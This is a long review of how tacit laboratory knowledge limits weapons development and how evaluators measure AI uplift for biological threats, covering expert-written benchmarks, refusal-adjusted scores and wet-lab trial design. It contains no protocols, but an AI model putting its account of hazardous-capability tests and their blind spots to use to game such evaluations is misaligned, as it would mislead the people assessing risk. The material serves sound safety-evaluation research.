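At least one failure was caused by a poor crystal rather than a lack of skill. Between the visits, the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 arrangements on a Russian crystal and never measured a quality factor above about 20 million. Checkhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had told them. Novices in an uplift study could likewise appear unskilled because they received a bad batch of material.

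Collins suggests that scientists publish how hard a procedure was, for example how many runs the first success took and how many a new sample takes now. Evaluators could ask experts for the same information. The answers would help evaluators decide how much time novices need in a trial and whether to warn novices that repeated failure is normal.

### Missing methods in biology

Two cases show that the problem arises in biology as well as with new physics apparatus. *Sorting Out the FACS* (William Hines and colleagues, 2014) describes two collaborating laboratories that could not match each other's results when they sorted cells from human breast tissue, although each laboratory's own results were consistent. They found the explanation only when their scientists worked side by side and noticed that they agitated the tissue differently while separating it into cells.

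Both groups were experienced, and neither needed years of practice to copy the other's way of agitating the tissue. They had not thought their methods worth mentioning. More interviews with members of one laboratory might not have revealed the difference, since everyone there agitated the tissue the same way. Comparing two laboratories that get different results is a better way to find such a step.

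*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (2021), by Timothy Errington and colleagues, describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to design a protocol without asking the paper's authors for clarification. Those authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help or did not reply. The team eventually repeated 50 experiments from 23 papers.

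The figure of 0 out of 193 does not measure tacit knowledge. Some of the missing details were presumably in a notebook, and an author who can supply details by email can put them into words. The team was also trying to follow the original experiments closely, which takes more information than getting a similar experiment to work. The finding is still useful for judging AI systems, because a model with access to all of these papers may lack the details they omit, unless it can find them elsewhere or infer them.

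### Nuclear weapons designers

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extended the argument to nuclear weapons design, which outsiders cannot observe. They argued that this work depends on know-how embodied in people. If design stopped for long enough and nobody trained successors, nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented, and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat part of the invention.

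The study drew partly on interviews with nearly 50 current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. MacKenzie reprints a version of it in *Knowing Machines* and explains that the interviews covered only unclassified matters. The designers could describe how they worked but not the features of particular weapons, so the interviewers could not compare what they heard with an actual design.

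The designers said that even their best computer programs left out some of the physics, and that experienced people had to judge which results to trust. One had tried and failed to put this judgement into a classified textbook. They thought a newcomer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Their estimates of how many experienced designers the United States had in the late 1980s ranged from about 50 to 70.

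MacKenzie and Spinardi warn against taking all of the designers' testimony at face value. Some of it was part of a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs are under threat have a reason to say that nobody could replace them. The designers had also spent their careers on highly refined weapons with little margin for error. Simpler designs are more forgiving, so it is more debatable whether they require judgement.

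Soviet scientists set out to copy the first American atomic bomb using a detailed description of the design from a spy. Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) report in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their work, that this took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The British also began by copying the American design, with help from scientists who had worked on the original, and they too took longer than the Americans.

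These delays do not measure how much know-how the documents lacked, because the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken time even with perfect instructions. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists materials, processing plants, money and capable institutions among the many things a country needs besides the will to build a bomb. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, the first test in every later country succeeded, which they accept counts against the strongest version of their argument. They also accept that people can bring relevant skills from civilian industry, and that they cannot rule out a cruder, quicker route to a bomb.

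Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes something closer to an experiment, in which the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to produce a credible design from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but nobody built it. The exercise therefore provides some evidence of how far public information can take a capable person on paper, but almost none about the skill of making things. Written tests of AI models have the same limitation.

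American officials worried enough about losing know-how to try eliciting it themselves. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that Los Alamos was bringing retired designers back for videotaped interviews, in the hope of recording details that blueprints could not show. The best measure of the tapes' value would be whether a newcomer could learn from them. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside changes to its materials and institutions.

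### Biological weapons programmes

Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have made similar arguments about biology. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel objects to threat assessments that focus on materials, equipment and published findings. She argues that analysts should study how scientists get experiments to work, including the skills and working relationships they rely on.

Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She concludes that specialised knowledge is the greatest barrier, and that a programme's progress depends on how well it creates such knowledge and passes it on. Secrecy makes this harder, because managers who want to avoid detection separate people who would otherwise learn from one another. Her findings concern communal tacit knowledge more than manual skill.

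The evidence is hard to check because many of the records are still closed. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, so its veterans were describing work from decades earlier. Ericsson and Simon would expect such accounts to contain much theorising. The people willing to talk may also differ from those who refuse, and veterans of a secret programme may have reasons to exaggerate the difficulty of their work or play down how far they got.

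State programmes may also be a poor guide to what a small group could do. A government that wants a reliable military weapon needs consistent production and an organisation to support it. A small group might settle for much less, although it would also have fewer people and less money.

Writers usually cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as their example of a small group. *Second Thoughts* describes how the cult, which had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists, released what it believed was a biological weapon from a rooftop, but nobody was harmed. The essay lists several mistakes and attributes them to a lack of experience with the specific steps involved.

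That explanation is plausible, but any one of several faults could alone have caused the failure, and some may have come from missing information or unchecked work rather than a lack of manual skill. This is also a single case, which people discuss because it failed so conspicuously. It shows that money and scientific training do not guarantee success, but it cannot show which missing skill was decisive.

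Biological attacks could be rare because few people attempt them, so their rarity does not show how difficult they are. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year, yet attacks remain extremely rare. In the same article, Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them.

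### The dispute over bench skill

The argument matters more now that AI systems can supply much of the written knowledge. In her Second Thoughts essay, Abi Olvera argues that many assessments of AI and biological risk leave out hands-on skill. She says people learn biology the way they learn plumbing or surgery, by failing repeatedly under someone who knows the work. A protocol may specify that a step be done gently, but how gently depends on the material and the equipment. A novice who gets it wrong ruins the sample without knowing why.

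In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera accepts that AI helps with research and planning, but argues that the remaining stages are physical and must all succeed. If seven steps each have a 50% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is less than 1%, so help with a few of them changes little.

Jia and colleagues at SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological risks, object to treating all of this as one barrier, and separate routine execution from expert judgement. They estimate that, beyond manual techniques, learning to run a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months, and learning to recognise common failures with documented fixes takes about as long. Adapting a protocol to local conditions takes months to years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, that training material for these is easy to find,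 and that many protocols tolerate mistakes.

To show that such skills are common, the paper cites the 131,500 American degrees awarded in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems, and teenagers who have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples are good evidence that ordinary people can learn basic laboratory work, but weaker evidence that they can learn it quickly and alone, because most students have teachers, working equipment and tested materials. The learning times in the paper were not measured; they are estimates based on the authors' combined laboratory experience of about 60 years.

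The two sides disagree less about how long manual skill takes to learn than their titles suggest. Second Thoughts notes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they pipette successfully. Fifty attempts at moving a liquid could fit into a few days, which is what Jia and colleagues estimate for supervised learners. Both sides also accept that expert judgement takes years to develop.

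Olvera disagrees with Jia and colleagues about which of these skills a harmful outcome requires. Olvera thinks the difficult stages call for the intuition of an experienced troubleshooter, while Jia and colleagues think the simplest route mostly avoids those stages. Collins's cases cannot settle this, because the physicists he studied were working on techniques that even their originators did not fully understand. The two laboratories that agitated tissue differently provide evidence for both views. The step was routine and easy to copy, which supports Jia and colleagues, but Olvera's view fits the fact that experienced scientists with written methods still got it "wrong" by each other's standards.

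They also differ over how quickly a person working alone would learn. Olvera's calculation assumes a single attempt at each step. If a person could instead tell at once when a step had failed and try it up to five times, with a 50% chance each time, the chance of passing each step would be about 97% (1 − 0.5^5), and the chance of passing all seven would be about 80%.

That figure is too optimistic for most real procedures. Materials run out, and someone who lacks a skill may fail in the same way five times. Olvera also points out that people who skip a check may discover a failure only three steps later, when they no longer know which step to repeat. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a beginner can recognise a failed step in time to try again, and whether an AI system can help with that. Historical accounts rarely record this, but researchers can study it in a trial on a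 harmless surrogate task by logging every attempt and asking participants whether they think it worked before telling them the result.

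## Written tests built from experts' unwritten knowledge

Evaluators can study part of that question without a laboratory. They describe a failed procedure in writing, ask a model what went wrong, and compare its answers with those of experts. Once they have the questions, they can test every new model without recruiting anyone, so developers rely on such tests to decide how dangerous a model might be. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the safety testing of a new model, OpenAI says it thinks learning laboratory skills, "especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting", is one of the main obstacles for a novice trying to create a known biological threat. OpenAI uses four written tests to estimate how much a model could help with this.

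### How experience becomes a question

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company built one of the four tests, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates in relevant fields wrote out protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol. Each question introduces a realistic mistake, describes the failed result, and calls for a short written answer. After a review by independent experts, OpenAI had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

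A sourdough baker following these instructions would write out her own two-day method. She might then change one step, such as leaving the shaped loaf overnight in a warm kitchen instead of the fridge. She would describe the resulting flat loaf and ask what went wrong.

This is a good way to collect weak tacit knowledge, because the baker has to write down things that no recipe book contains. She also chose the mistake herself, so the answer key rests on more than her opinion. But if she has never left a loaf out overnight, her description of the result is a guess about an imaginary situation, the kind of report Ericsson and Simon trusted least. A flat loaf can also have several causes. If neither she nor a reviewer thinks of a weak starter, a test-taker who gives that reasonable answer will lose the mark.

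OpenAI made another of the tests with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous biological agents in national security settings. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The tacit knowledge questions are meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, who would have to track down researchers who wrote relevant papers or know the right people. The troubleshooting questions are meant to have answers known only to people who have tried the protocol. Both definitions concern where someone could find the answer and don't require it to be hard to put into words, so the set mostly tests weak tacit knowledge.

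To test its earlier o1 model, OpenAI also used 50 open-ended questions based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists had to solve in their careers. This is closer to the critical decision method because each question starts from a real incident.

The best-known of the four tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions. Virologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions and reviewed one another's work. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with an image, and gives between four and ten statements about it. A person or model gets the mark only by selecting every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio chose methods that could be misused but left out overtly hazardous material.

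The images can convey a cue that the author recognises but cannot describe. For example, a baker who can't explain what under-risen dough looks like inside can still photograph it, though the photograph won't show how the dough feels.

OpenAI's fourth test, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, has 108 questions about serious errors introduced into common published protocols. The original was multiple-choice, and OpenAI removed the options to make the test harder and more realistic.

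Expert review catches mistakes, but it may also remove some of the most valuable questions. A reviewer who doesn't know a trick may mistake it for an error. If the two laboratories that agitated breast tissue differently had reviewed each other's questions, each might have rejected the other's answer. Questions that every reviewer accepts will tend to cover what experts already share and omit the local knowledge that people pick up by visiting a laboratory.

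Test makers also have to stop a model from looking up the answers. OpenAI has never published the Gryphon set, and for TroubleshootingBench it asked for protocols that are not online. When OpenAI let models browse the web during the other two tests, it blocked a list of websites, used a classifier to flag signs of cheating, and had people review every flagged attempt. These precautions make the questions themselves hard to find, but an answer could still be in an old forum post, and a model that found it there would be giving a novice the help that evaluators want to measure.

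### What the expert baselines mean

An expert baseline is the score of human experts on the same test. The 36 virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test averaged only 22.1%, mostly because they had to judge every statement in a question correctly to get credit. On a question with six statements, someone who judges each statement correctly 78% of the time gets all six right only about 22% of the time (0.78^6), while someone who is right 90% of the time gets all six about 53% of the time. A modest difference in knowledge can therefore more than double the score. This calculation treats the statements as independent, which they probably aren't.

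The tests also differ in how likely a guess is to be right. The chance is 25% on the Gryphon set, but on a virology question with six statements, only one of the 64 possible selections is right. The expert baselines of 80% on the Gryphon set and 22% on the virology test therefore don't show that the Gryphon questions are easier for experts.

The Gryphon set has three baselines of its own:

- 57%, the score of the median expert.
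- 63%, the score of the expert at the 80th percentile.
- 80%, the "consensus" score, which comes from marking the experts' most common answer to each question.

The consensus score is higher because experts make different mistakes, so taking their most common answer removes many of them. In 2025, OpenAI reported that every model it compared on the set scored above the 63% mark but below the 80% consensus score. Whether the models outperformed the experts therefore depends on which score is used as the baseline.

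A single expert is the better comparison if the concern is that a model could replace a knowledgeable accomplice, and the experts' consensus is better if the concern is that the model could replace a team. Neither comparison measures uplift, because a written test of a model alone cannot show how much the model would help someone who already has a search engine.

Some of the baselines also depend on very few people. OpenAI's baseline for TroubleshootingBench is 36.4%, the 80th percentile of scores from 12 scientists. That is roughly the third-best score, so one strong or weak recruit could change it noticeably.

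Many practitioners also do surprisingly badly on this test of practical knowledge. If most of these scientists get nearly two-thirds of the questions wrong and still run successful experiments, the questions must cover much that a competent person does not need to know. They may concern other people's protocols or rare failures, or the answer keys may be too narrow. This makes the score a weaker measure of the knowledge a novice would need.

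### Scores in 2026

The Astra card has the most recent published results for all four tests. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology requests, so it gives two scores for each test, counting refusals as wrong answers in the first and as right answers in the second.

| Test | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
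| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge set | 80% (consensus) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Refusals matter most on the Gryphon set. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60, so Astra apparently refused or sidestepped about 16 questions and answered 38 of the other 44 correctly. To match the expert consensus, which scored 48, Astra would have had to answer 10 of the avoided questions correctly. The scores don't show whether it could have, and those questions may also be the most sensitive ones.

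Its raw score is even lower than the 69% that OpenAI's 2024 *GPT-4o* system card reports from pooling ten of the model's answers to each question. The newer model is unlikely to have less knowledge.

Another option is to leave out the refused questions, which would give Astra about 86% on the Gryphon set. SecureBio does this in some of its comparisons, but it lets a model score well while refusing most of the questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 outscored a much newer OpenAI model on a test about human pathogens, but it answered fewer than 10% of the questions. The fairest solution is to test a version of the model without refusal training, as OpenAI does for some of its tests of more advanced biological design.

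OpenAI counts three of the four results as above its marks, including the Gryphon set. It treats Astra as having "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, but it calls this a precaution and says wet-lab studies may change the conclusion. It also suspects that models have reached the ceiling of the Gryphon set and are close to it on TroubleshootingBench, and is considering retiring both. In August 2025, every model OpenAI compared still scored below the expert mark on TroubleshootingBench, so the test was useful for little more than a year.

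Astra's weakest result was 41% on ProtocolQA, which tests errors in published protocols. It scored 48% on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished ones. If a model's main difficulty were unwritten knowledge, one would expect it to score lower on TroubleshootingBench. How the questions were written and marked may matter as much as how tacit the knowledge is.

In April 2026, SecureBio gave its Virology Capabilities Test to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. On another SecureBio test, of very rare biological knowledge, the same model outscored every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Experts often answer only some of the questions, so a model's rank among them can depend on very little evidence.

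Other developers make weaker claims about what the virology test measures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". That is a reasonable reading, because a model can answer a question about a failed experiment without anyone rerunning the experiment.

### Novices take the tests

The scores so far come from models working alone. Several earlier trials gave people a model and graded what they wrote. In 2024, the research organisation RAND published a red-team study in which teams playing attackers wrote plans with and without a language model. It found no significant difference in the plans' viability. For GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions about each stage of creating a biological threat with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version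 that did not refuse.

Anthropic ran trials with novices for its Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 models, and the results contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. These trials were steps towards measuring uplift, but a grader cannot tell from a written plan whether its author could carry it out.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) combined the two approaches by having novices take the written tests. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. "In silico" means on a computer, and the study involved no laboratory work.

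Participants in one arm could use web search but no AI, while those in the other could also use AI models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten people without scientific backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English and film, took six sets of written questions over two months, alternating between the arms. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds worked on long design and coding tasks, usually one each, and stayed in one arm. Participants had up to 90 minutes for each question in most of the written sets, four or six hours in the harder ones, and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

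Overall, access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, an uplift of about 12 or 13 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) in the results section indicates. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy the odds are about 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. The ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. If it were 4.16, novices with AI would have scored about 21%.

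On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with web search and 27.7% with AI, while experts scored 22.2%. The 5.1% score is the best available evidence that the answers are hard to look up, because those novices had up to an hour and a half per question and still either couldn't find the answer or didn't recognise it.

The comparison with experts is less convincing. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so they could not use much of their communal knowledge. On a test of basic molecular biology techniques, they still did better than novices with AI, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

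The written test results also depend on just ten people, and typically only two of them answered each question. One unusually able or careless participant could therefore affect the results for a whole test, although having everyone in this group work in both arms reduces this problem. Some of the ten may also have been unusually good at using AI, since both groups included people who had evaluated models before.

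The exception was the 13-hour task, Long-Form Virology. People without AI averaged 58.2% and people with it 53.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone had received the scientific paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI had less to add because participants only had to read the right literature, not find it. If so, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding information, and would shrink for anyone who already had the right document.

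However, only about 15 people took part, too few to reliably detect a moderate benefit. The participants' instructions also left out a section that three of the ten marking criteria for the final part depended on. Zhang and colleagues dropped those criteria for the participants, but the models had received the full instructions and all ten criteria. The omission therefore affects the comparison between people and models more than the comparison between the two arms.

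Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. About 80% of the participants with AI asked it directly for an answer at some point, and one wrote afterwards that they had been finding answers more than learning the underlying principles. A high score in this study therefore partly reflects how faithfully someone passes on a model's answers.

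That could still be dangerous, since a person who can get the right advice whenever he needs it has less reason to learn. But the participants could paste in a question that an expert had already written, which a beginner at the bench cannot do.

### What a question cannot contain

A written question can contain only what its author noticed, remembered and could express in words or pictures. A phlebotomist who sums up inserting the needle as "I go in" won't write a question about anchoring the vein. Reviewers probably won't notice the omission, because their job is to check the questions they are given. Even a perfect score would therefore show only that a model has mastered the part of experts' knowledge that the question writers thought of and could express.

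Nobody has measured how large that part is. An author at a desk has more time than the surgeons who left so much out while teaching, but usually has no interviewer to ask what she omitted. A developer could test how much the lack of an interviewer matters by giving only half the authors a cognitive task analysis interview before they write their questions.

Whoever writes a troubleshooting question has also done some of the diagnosis already. To describe a failed loaf as "flat, with a tight crumb and a pale crust", the writer has to know that the crumb and the crust are worth mentioning. A beginner may see only a bad loaf, or not realise anything is wrong until he cuts it. Multiple-choice questions go further by including the right answer among the options, which can remind people of knowledge they would not have thought to use, as specific questions did for the typists.

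A model may also have learned useful information that none of the test's authors thought of, perhaps from beginners' forums, where people describe problems that experts no longer have. This information earns no credit on a test written entirely by experts, so the test could understate how much the model would help a novice.

Even so, the knowledge experts can put into words may matter most. Diagnosing a failure is mostly deliberate thought, which experts can report fairly well, and beginners often lack this skill. If Jia and colleagues are right that diagnosis takes far longer to learn than manual technique, a novice could practice for a few weeks to learn the skills experts can't put into words, and get from a model the advice that would otherwise take years of experience.

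This is a good argument for testing troubleshooting, but it assumes that the novice can use the diagnosis. He has to notice the failure, describe it well enough for the model to recognise it, and carry out the remedy without hands-on experience. He also has to judge whether the advice is good. In Zhang and colleagues' study, when participants with AI were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without AI.

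However, a written test usually allows only one final answer, while a baker whose first remedy fails can go back to the model and try a second.

Evaluators could measure part of this loss with a harmless task. Beginners would each bake a loaf, photograph it and describe what was wrong with it. An experienced baker would describe the same loaves, and a model would diagnose each loaf twice, once from each description. If the model did nearly as well with the beginners' descriptions, the existing tests would be a better guide to how much help novices can get than they now seem. If it did much worse, part of the score on those tests would depend on the expertise of the people who wrote the questions. Evaluators would need a hands-on trial to find out whether the beginners' next loaves were any better.

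Low scores have therefore been more informative than high ones. If a model cannot answer experts' questions about failed procedures, even after the developer has tried hard to get its best performance and has accounted for refusals, it is unlikely to be much help when a novice's procedure fails. When models scored below the experts, developers could argue that the risk was limited. Now that models score above most of the expert baselines, the tests no longer support that argument, and they cannot show how large the uplift is. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as a risk while waiting for better evidence is consistent with this.

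### The cost of secrecy

Developers have two reasons to keep such tests private. The first is that published questions can end up in later models' training data, and a model that has memorised the answers will look more capable than it is. People can also find published questions. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants came across complete questions from two public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data early on one of the tests. The second reason is that a collection of expert answers about what goes wrong in hazardous procedures, and how to fix it, could help somebody do harm.

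Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. They cannot tell whether a question has two right answers, whether the authors focused on the problems that stop beginners, or whether the experts who set the baseline worked in the right field. They must rely on short descriptions from the developers, which do not always agree.

In 2025, OpenAI described a set of 350 virology questions from SecureBio on which the average human score was 40%. By 2026, it was reporting 322 questions and an average human score of 22.1%. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the total as 279 and says the developer used only the 107 that need no images. These differences may have a simple explanation, such as different versions or scoring rules, but readers who want to compare the results cannot check it.

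OpenAI has also changed how it describes the 54% mark for ProtocolQA. In 2025 it called the mark the expert consensus and gave the experts' median score as 42%. In 2026 it called the mark the 80th percentile. Astra's adjusted score of 45.4% is below the mark but above the median expert's score.

As an outside organisation that holds the test, SecureBio can give the same questions to models from several companies, so nobody has to trust a developer to score its own models. But it depends on developers for access, and it had the GPT-5.5 versions for only about a week. It also wrote the questions, so its testing checks the developers' scores but not its own answer key. The Gryphon set has had even less outside scrutiny, because OpenAI helped write it, holds it and reports the results.

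Developers can be more open about tests on harmless subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* announces the public release of ten representative questions from a test of genetic data analysis. OpenAI generated the data for that test, so it knows the right answers without relying on an expert's memory.

The holder of a hazardous test could not publish its questions, but could publish statistics on each one, such as how many experts answered it correctly and how many reviewers disputed the answer key. The holder could also ask a group of bakers to write a test under the same instructions, then publish that test in full. Other researchers could check its answers in a kitchen and see whether people who score well bake better bread.

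## How a human uplift trial is designed

Designing a trial in which beginners carry out a task requires experts' judgement at almost every stage, even though the trial does not depend on a question writer having noticed the right clues.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 wet-lab trial, the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 novices worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for a more dangerous workflow. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use AI models.

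### The threat model

A threat model describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) argue for settling the threat model before anything else in a trial's design in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In their trial, 527 novices wrote attack plans that nobody carried out. The designers fixed the minimum scale of harm, the stages each plan had to cover, and the imaginary attacker's background and budget.

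Experts supply the list of stages. If they miss a stage where most beginners fail, the trial may overstate or understate the danger. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so their trial cannot show how much AI helps with either.

The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed thought narrowing the routes was unavoidable. One, who was designing a cybersecurity study, worried that nobody would care about uplift on an unrealistic task. Paskov and colleagues think a narrow task is defensible if researchers state its limits and match it to their question. Some interviewees proposed that several organisations contribute to a shared library of tasks. A library would cover more routes than any single study, but if the same few specialists chose all the tasks, it would leave out whatever they overlooked.

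Some threats are much harder to study than others. The wet-lab trial directly addressed only novices doing established laboratory work, as Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, points out in a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Teams of experts would be harder to recruit, and success would be harder to define if they were designing something new.

### The surrogate task

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, drew up five requirements for a surrogate task, the safer stand-in for the dangerous one, after running a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos. In order of importance, the task should be:

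- Safe, even if a beginner makes any of the likely mistakes.
- Resolving, meaning that very few people without AI can finish it.
- Representative of what the threat model involves, including the equipment.
- Segmented, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.
- Objective, so that success does not depend on an observer's opinion.

The second requirement is needed because uplift is hard to detect when the task is easy. If 95 of 100 people finish without AI, AI can add at most 5 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues found their task too easy, but their staff had helped people who were stuck, so its real difficulty is uncertain. They suggest making a representative task harder with time limits, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. However, a trial with mislabelled samples partly measures how well AI helps people spot a wrong label, which may not be what stops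 a real beginner. A task can also be too hard. If almost nobody in either group finishes, the groups will look alike whatever AI contributes.

Tacit knowledge matters most when judging whether the test task represents the real one. Suppose researchers test beginners on a rubber practice arm whose vein stays in place. A phlebotomist who holds real veins still without thinking about it may not notice that the rubber arm doesn't require this. Beginners will then succeed without doing it, and a chatbot's good advice about rolling veins won't affect the result. Researchers might discover the problem by having the phlebotomist do both tasks and asking her where they felt different.

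Designers must also choose between giving participants a protocol, which focuses the trial on hands-on skill, and giving them only a goal. Hong and colleagues gave only goals, and their list of available materials included irrelevant ones, so AI could help with planning as well as bench work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, describes the trade-off between protocols and goals in an appendix based on interviews with people who had run uplift studies. Several interviewees recommended piloting a task before recruiting many people, and many found purely written tasks "highly dubious" as stand-ins for real threats.

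### Participants

When researchers choose participants to stand in for attackers, they need experts to tell them which kinds of experience matter. For most kinds of weapon, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college course in a relevant science but excluded anyone with a degree in it. Hong and colleagues allowed at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, and half of their participants came from biological fields.

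A poorly chosen limit on participants' prior experience changes the control group's success rate. In a trial of drawing blood, a designer might exclude nurses but admit veterinary assistants who take blood from dogs every day. Many of them would succeed without AI, so the trial would show little uplift. If the designer excluded everyone who had ever held a syringe, the participants might be less capable than the people in the threat model.

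McCaslin and colleagues note that some organisations recruit their own employees or people with security clearance. AI company employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and coworkers may help one another. Participants' motivation also matters, because threat models often assume a persistent attacker. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the study.

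Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison is also unfair if one group happens to be better at using AI. Interviewees had dealt with this by testing participants' AI skill at recruitment, balancing the groups on it, training everyone, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of general AI training before assigning them to groups. McCaslin and colleagues explain that the control group should have the training too, because lessons given only to the AI group may teach that group something about the task.

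### The comparison group

The control condition determines what the trial measures. Hong and colleagues let their control group use search engines, videos and textbooks, and read discussion forums without posting. The researchers blocked email, messaging, AI websites and the AI summaries in search results.

Experts can tell the trial's designer how people normally learn what the manuals leave out. The laser builders Collins studied learned it by telephone. A trial that bans telephone calls suits a threat model in which someone works alone, but it could overstate how much AI helps someone who can call a knowledgeable friend.

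In a small written-plan trial, *Beam Model Technical Report* compares a pre-release model with a rival's model that people could already use. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much one more release would add to the risk. It also let the researchers hide which model each person had. In an ordinary uplift trial, people know whether they have AI, and may try harder or give up sooner because of what they expect from it. The report concludes that neither model offers material uplift, but the comparison cannot show this, because two models that help equally will produce equal scores however much they help. The conclusion would have to rest on the plans being poor in absolute terms.

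Paskov and colleagues distinguish two ways AI can reach the control group. In contamination, members of the group use a forbidden model themselves. In spillover, they learn from someone who has used one, for example over lunch. Both make the groups more alike. If AI raises success from 20% to 30%, and 30 of 100 people in the control group secretly get the full benefit, 23 of the 100 will succeed and the measured uplift will be 7 points instead of 10.

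Interviewees suggested restricted laptops, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" at the end in which people can admit to cheating without losing pay. Hong and colleagues used restricted laptops and separate rooms, and asked about AI use in an exit survey. Bonuses simulate an attacker's motivation but also give the control group a reason to cheat. Groups can also interfere with each other without cheating. McCaslin and colleagues warn that in a shared laboratory, one person's contaminated equipment can ruin everybody else's samples.

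### AI access and duration

The AI system can change during a trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found that a model which had been willing to run code and install tools later refused far more often, although its name hadn't changed. The interviewee said that over a three-month study this meant "comparing apples and oranges". If all participants get the change on the same day, the comparison between groups can still be valid, but it measures the effect of a changing product rather than of one model. If some participants get it earlier than others, the comparison becomes less reliable. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

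Hong and colleagues added new models from three developers as they came out and let participants switch between them. This design is closer to how people use AI, but it cannot show whether any one model is safe to release. The models ran without safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), because a trial with the filters on would have measured the filters as well as the models.

Experts help set a trial's duration mainly by knowing how long people take to learn and how often they fail at first. If the trial is too short, beginners may run out of time on a task they would have mastered, and AI may look useless even though it put them weeks ahead. If the trial is long enough for almost everyone to succeed, comparing final success rates will miss any speedup from AI. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts over 39 four-hour sessions. At Los Alamos, participants had two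 attempts at a three-day task, and an expert helped when they got stuck. The help let more people reach the later stages, but it also gave both groups some of the know-how that the trial was meant to show they lacked.

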